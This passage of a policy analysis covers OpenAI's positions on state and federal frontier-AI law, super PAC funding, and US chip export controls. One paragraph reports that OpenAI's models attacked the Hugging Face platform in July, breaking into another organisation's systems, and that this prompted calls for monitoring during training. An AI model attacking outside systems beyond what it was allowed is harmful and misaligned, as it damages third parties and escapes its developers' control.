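He did not want states to go much further. He thought they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out technical reviews that require classified information. He warned that extra requirements would bring back a patchwork of state rules and take money from safety work, especially at small companies.

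Kwon had wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. Two years later, OpenAI accepted that a state could require developers to disclose catastrophic risks and hire an auditor, but still did not want the state to judge whether a model was safe. By that standard, OpenAI would accept the audits in SB 1047 but probably not its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Nathan Calvin, who followed OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, questioned the term in a post that The Next Web quoted: "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me." Lehane's approach does, though, depart from the usual reason for leaving policy to states, which is that they can try different rules and learn from the results. He wants that kind of experiment in areas such as youth protection and energy, but on frontier safety he wants states to copy one another.

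### Asking California for more

On 21 August 2026, two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to go beyond the common model by amending SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems, and to strengthen security throughout development.

The reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the attack, so the public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers.

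Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra duties could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that young companies often could not afford compliance. SB 53's revenue threshold limits that risk for now.

On 9 September Lehane endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813 would set up a process for the state to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
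- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or desktop machines for producing it, follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, but did not say which bills he meant. All four had passed the legislature, so the announcement could influence only Newsom's decision to sign or veto them. OpenAI had already written to Newsom on 28 August in support of SB 1119 (OpenAI, 2026).

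OpenAI made its largest concession on SB 813, where it was willing to let California help decide who was qualified to carry out technical assessments until Congress acted. It still preferred federal rules for these assessments, because assessors need consistent standards and access to sensitive information. AB 1864 also dealt with biological weapons, a risk that Kwon had wanted to leave to the federal government, but the bill relied on federal standards and put no duties on AI developers.

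### Preemption after reverse federalism

OpenAI supports state laws on frontier AI as a temporary measure, since its June 2026 blueprint still asked Congress to preempt them. This is compatible with reverse federalism, in which states write the first version of a law and Congress replaces it.

The terms had improved since 2025. Companies would no longer gain an exemption just by volunteering for tests. States would give up their laws in return for mandatory federal duties on companies, such as the annual audits.

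Whether that is a good exchange depends on how strong the federal law is. If Congress preempted Illinois's audit requirement and passed a weaker one, safety rules would get worse. Lehane said in September that harmonisation did not mean "freezing requirements in place", but preemption would stop states from raising the standard on the risks it covered, so only the federal government could respond if models became more dangerous.

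Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was sceptical of the industry's change of position. According to The Next Web, he pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

### The super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped pay for a separate campaign to override state AI laws, run by the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as another major backer. Fortune (2025) reported that the group and its affiliates planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI and opposing those they saw as holding the industry back.

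Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC $12.5 million. It had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*), about a third of it from the couple. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $50 million (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). The firm is also an investor in OpenAI.

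In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. The super PAC also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Transformer found that the groups softened their position in 2026 as OpenAI changed its own. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed. The super PAC continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation.

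OpenAI denies that Leading the Future represents it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that OpenAI had never given money to a super PAC. It also said that it did not direct the group or have visibility into its operations.

That account omitted Lehane's part in setting up the group. OpenAI told Transformer that people creating the super PAC had consulted him in 2025, but that he was not currently involved. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, listed OpenAI among his four funders in a text message in May. He later said that corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had funded the nonprofit.

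Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, although OpenAI said that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell from public filings who funded it. No one disputes that Lehane gave early advice, which makes the separation less complete than the June statement implied.

Fearn reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that by October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed the retreat to pressure from employees.

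## Export controls: which countries should get American chips and models

In July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Altman published *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* in the Washington Post, calling for a coalition of like-minded countries led by the United States. He warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

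According to the extracts in Axios (2024), Altman wanted "clarity around how the United States intends to implement export controls" and rules on which chips, training data and code could be kept in foreign data centres. He did not say whether the controls should be tighter or looser, or which countries belonged in the coalition. Members would get open-source models, and those that followed "democratic AI protocols" might draw on a fund to expand their computing capacity. Altman thought setting safety norms would require continuing dialogue with China.

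OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, published on 13 January 2025, asked for export policies that would let companies "securely share frontier models with US allies and partner nations", while limiting exports to adversaries that might misuse the models or steal the technology. It warned that $175 billion in global investment funds would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract the money. The Blueprint did not explain how to tell a partner from an adversary. The Biden administration published its own method for doing so the same day.

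### The AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination:

- The top tier held 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on.
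- The middle tier held about 120 countries, by MeriTalk's count, and each had a cap on the chips it could receive.
- The bottom tier held China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The government would normally refuse their applications, as it had before.

Each middle-tier country was capped at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by giving the United States suitable security assurances.

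The cap had two main exceptions. A buyer could receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A data-centre company that passed a security review could install up to about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. American cloud companies could get a broader approval to build around the world, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

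The caps still allowed large training runs. At the speed used earlier to estimate training costs, 50,000 H100s working together would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. The Bureau meant to let middle-tier countries build models less advanced than those at the frontier, and it expected the largest American clusters to keep growing.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The Bureau exempted published weights, along with closed models less capable than the best open model, because an adversary would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one it could already download.

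The weight control was a smaller obstacle for OpenAI than the caps, which limited where it and its partners could build large data centres. A company based in the United States could store its weights in a middle-tier country if it met the security conditions, though a local company would normally be refused the weights. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so OpenAI could have kept selling ChatGPT everywhere it already did.

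### OpenAI's March 2025 proposal

In the export section of his March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers but changing how the government sorted countries into them. He defined the total addressable market, a sales term for everyone who might buy a product, as the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market, the part a company can realistically reach, consisted of the countries that preferred to build AI "on democratic rails". He wanted the government to help as many of these countries as possible commit to doing so.

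The top tier would grow to include countries that committed to democratic AI principles and posed a low risk of chips being diverted to places such as China. Lehane wanted to abolish the caps on computing power. In return, data centres would have to meet security requirements, avoid Chinese equipment and stay under the control of companies based in top-tier countries. He also wanted the United States to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

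The middle tier would include only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China or its partners. Buyers in these countries could still get advanced chips by meeting the top tier's security standards and adding further protections, possibly including hardware built to prevent diversion. A country could move to the top tier by improving its controls.

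China, a small group of countries aligned with it, and other countries under a US arms embargo would stay in the bottom tier. Lehane would keep the existing chip controls on them and suggested extending these to chips used for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and reinforcement learning. He was much less keen on controlling model weights, and said such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against getting more countries to use it.

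The diffusion rule put Portugal in the middle tier. OpenAI's proposal would move it to the top tier, assuming it has no record of diverted chips and would accept OpenAI's democratic principles.

| | Diffusion rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Middle | Top |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | About 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with government assurances | None |
| One large data-centre company | Up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, after a security review | No numerical limit, but security requirements apply |
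| Closed weights above 10^26, held by a Portuguese company | Licence normally refused | Light controls or none |

OpenAI's scheme is better for a country like Portugal, where a security requirement could do almost everything a numerical cap does. The scheme is less clear about a country that has never diverted chips but will not commit to democratic principles. Lehane's criteria exclude such a country from the top tier, but it has no record of diversion to put it in the middle tier and may have no ties to China. Several wealthy autocracies that want AI data centres could fit that description.

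### Market share and smuggling

OpenAI's main argument for exporting widely is that countries refused American technology will buy Chinese technology instead. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, made the same point at a Senate hearing in May 2025, saying that countries eager for AI would choose whatever was available (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

This argument is more convincing for models than for chips. A Chinese developer can offer a free model worldwide at once, as DeepSeek did, but a Chinese chipmaker must make every chip it exports. Even so, China may hold back its best models. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced systems. He saw this as a reason for the United States to spread its own technology faster. It could equally mean that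 Washington has more time to check its customers, because they would have fewer advanced Chinese alternatives.

On a less flattering reading, OpenAI was asking for a larger market. Each country promoted to the top tier would be a place to sell models and build data centres, and Lehane's own vocabulary suggests this reading. OpenAI's commercial interest gives it a reason to underestimate the risk that chips will be diverted, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

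The Bureau required licences worldwide because of that risk, citing reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. OpenAI's test for the middle tier is based on past events, so a country could stay in the top tier until smugglers had already used it.

Anthropic supported the diffusion rule as a way to stop such smuggling, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for a lower limit on the chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could get without review, which the rule set at 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and it asked for controls on the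 H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on keeping the best chips from China and on securing data centres. They disagreed about whether a country with a clean record should have to show it can be trusted before getting American chips. Anthropic's preference for requiring this is safer for very large sites, because chips are hard to recover once they go missing. For ordinary purchases by low-risk countries, OpenAI's approach would save a lot of paperwork and add little security risk.

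### After the rescission

Senator Cruz announced at the Senate hearing on 8 May 2025 that President Trump planned to rescind the rule. Altman welcomed the decision but accepted that some constraints would be necessary. He said other countries should be able to build with American technology, use OpenAI's models and "sort of be in our orbit".

The Commerce Department made the decision official five days later, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to "second-tier status". The Bureau promised a replacement but gave no date.

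Older rules still controlled chip exports to more than 40 countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Bureau also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips probably violated US export controls, which was close to the ban OpenAI wanted. The administration removed the caps, as OpenAI had asked, but went further than the company's request by scrapping the tiers as well.

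OpenAI was already planning to build abroad. On 7 May, the day before the hearing, it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres and adopt its products. Two weeks later it announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi.

The diffusion rule would have put the United Arab Emirates in the middle tier, with a national cap of 50,000 H100s. Those chips would have used about 70 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Stargate UAE was more than ten times that size. It might still have gone ahead under the exemptions for approved companies, but only with strict limits on how much each could install. OpenAI's project in Norway, announced that July, would have faced no national cap because Norway was in the top tier.

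The Emirates project is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated principles. The country is a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections, so it is not an obvious candidate for a tier reserved for governments that use AI to give citizens more freedom. OpenAI can argue that American-run data centres will give the United States some influence there and keep Chinese suppliers out, but that strategic argument would apply to almost any government willing to buy American.

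### Chip sales to China

In March 2025 OpenAI wanted to keep the controls on China and perhaps extend them, but in August Altman said of export controls, "My instinct is that doesn't work." In the CNBC interview, quoted by OODA Loop, he explained that the government might control the wrong thing, or China might build its own chip factories. He also thought China could probably expand its capacity for running models faster than the United States could. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* took him to mean that export controls alone would not slow China down. That is compatible with keeping the controls, though his remarks gave Congress little reason to tighten them.

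OpenAI then seems to have stopped pushing for controls on chip sales to China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, relayed a Politico report in which congressional aides and lobbyists described this change. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, is a major supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it. That gives OpenAI a motive to stay quiet, though it does not prove that Nvidia asked it to.

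In an internal channel, Noam Brown, a senior research scientist at OpenAI, posted a news story about the company's changing stance and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

In November OpenAI took a side again, backing a push in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Seyfferth (2026), *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*. This is its most recent stated position, and it is much closer to the company's March 2025 submission than to Altman's remarks that August.

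It also puts OpenAI at odds with part of the administration. About a week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Congress had just released information about the Commerce Department's approval of Nvidia and AMD sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

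### Copying and access to models

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese developer from distilling a strong American model, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Distillation requires access to the strong model but not to its weights, so the diffusion rule's control on weights would not have prevented it either.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China about its concerns, accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to free-ride on American research and of finding new ways to hide it. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on both chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train outside models, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules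 Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). These limits are hard to enforce against a company in China that hides its identity.

The government can also take the blunter step of cutting off foreign users, as its export controls on Anthropic did in June 2026. It soon lifted that ban, after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). A lasting ban would defeat OpenAI's export strategy, because allies would lose access along with adversaries.

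Altman instead proposes a US-led international forum that would share technology with countries that follow its rules. This revives the coalition he proposed in 2024. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* observed that he and Amodei agree about the threat from authoritarian governments, but Altman puts more weight on building data centres and reaching allied countries first.

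SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant but can see little of what a laboratory trains inside a data centre. The forum could best enforce its rules by withholding chips and models from members that broke them. Washington would then again have to decide which countries qualify, and it would need export controls to enforce that decision.
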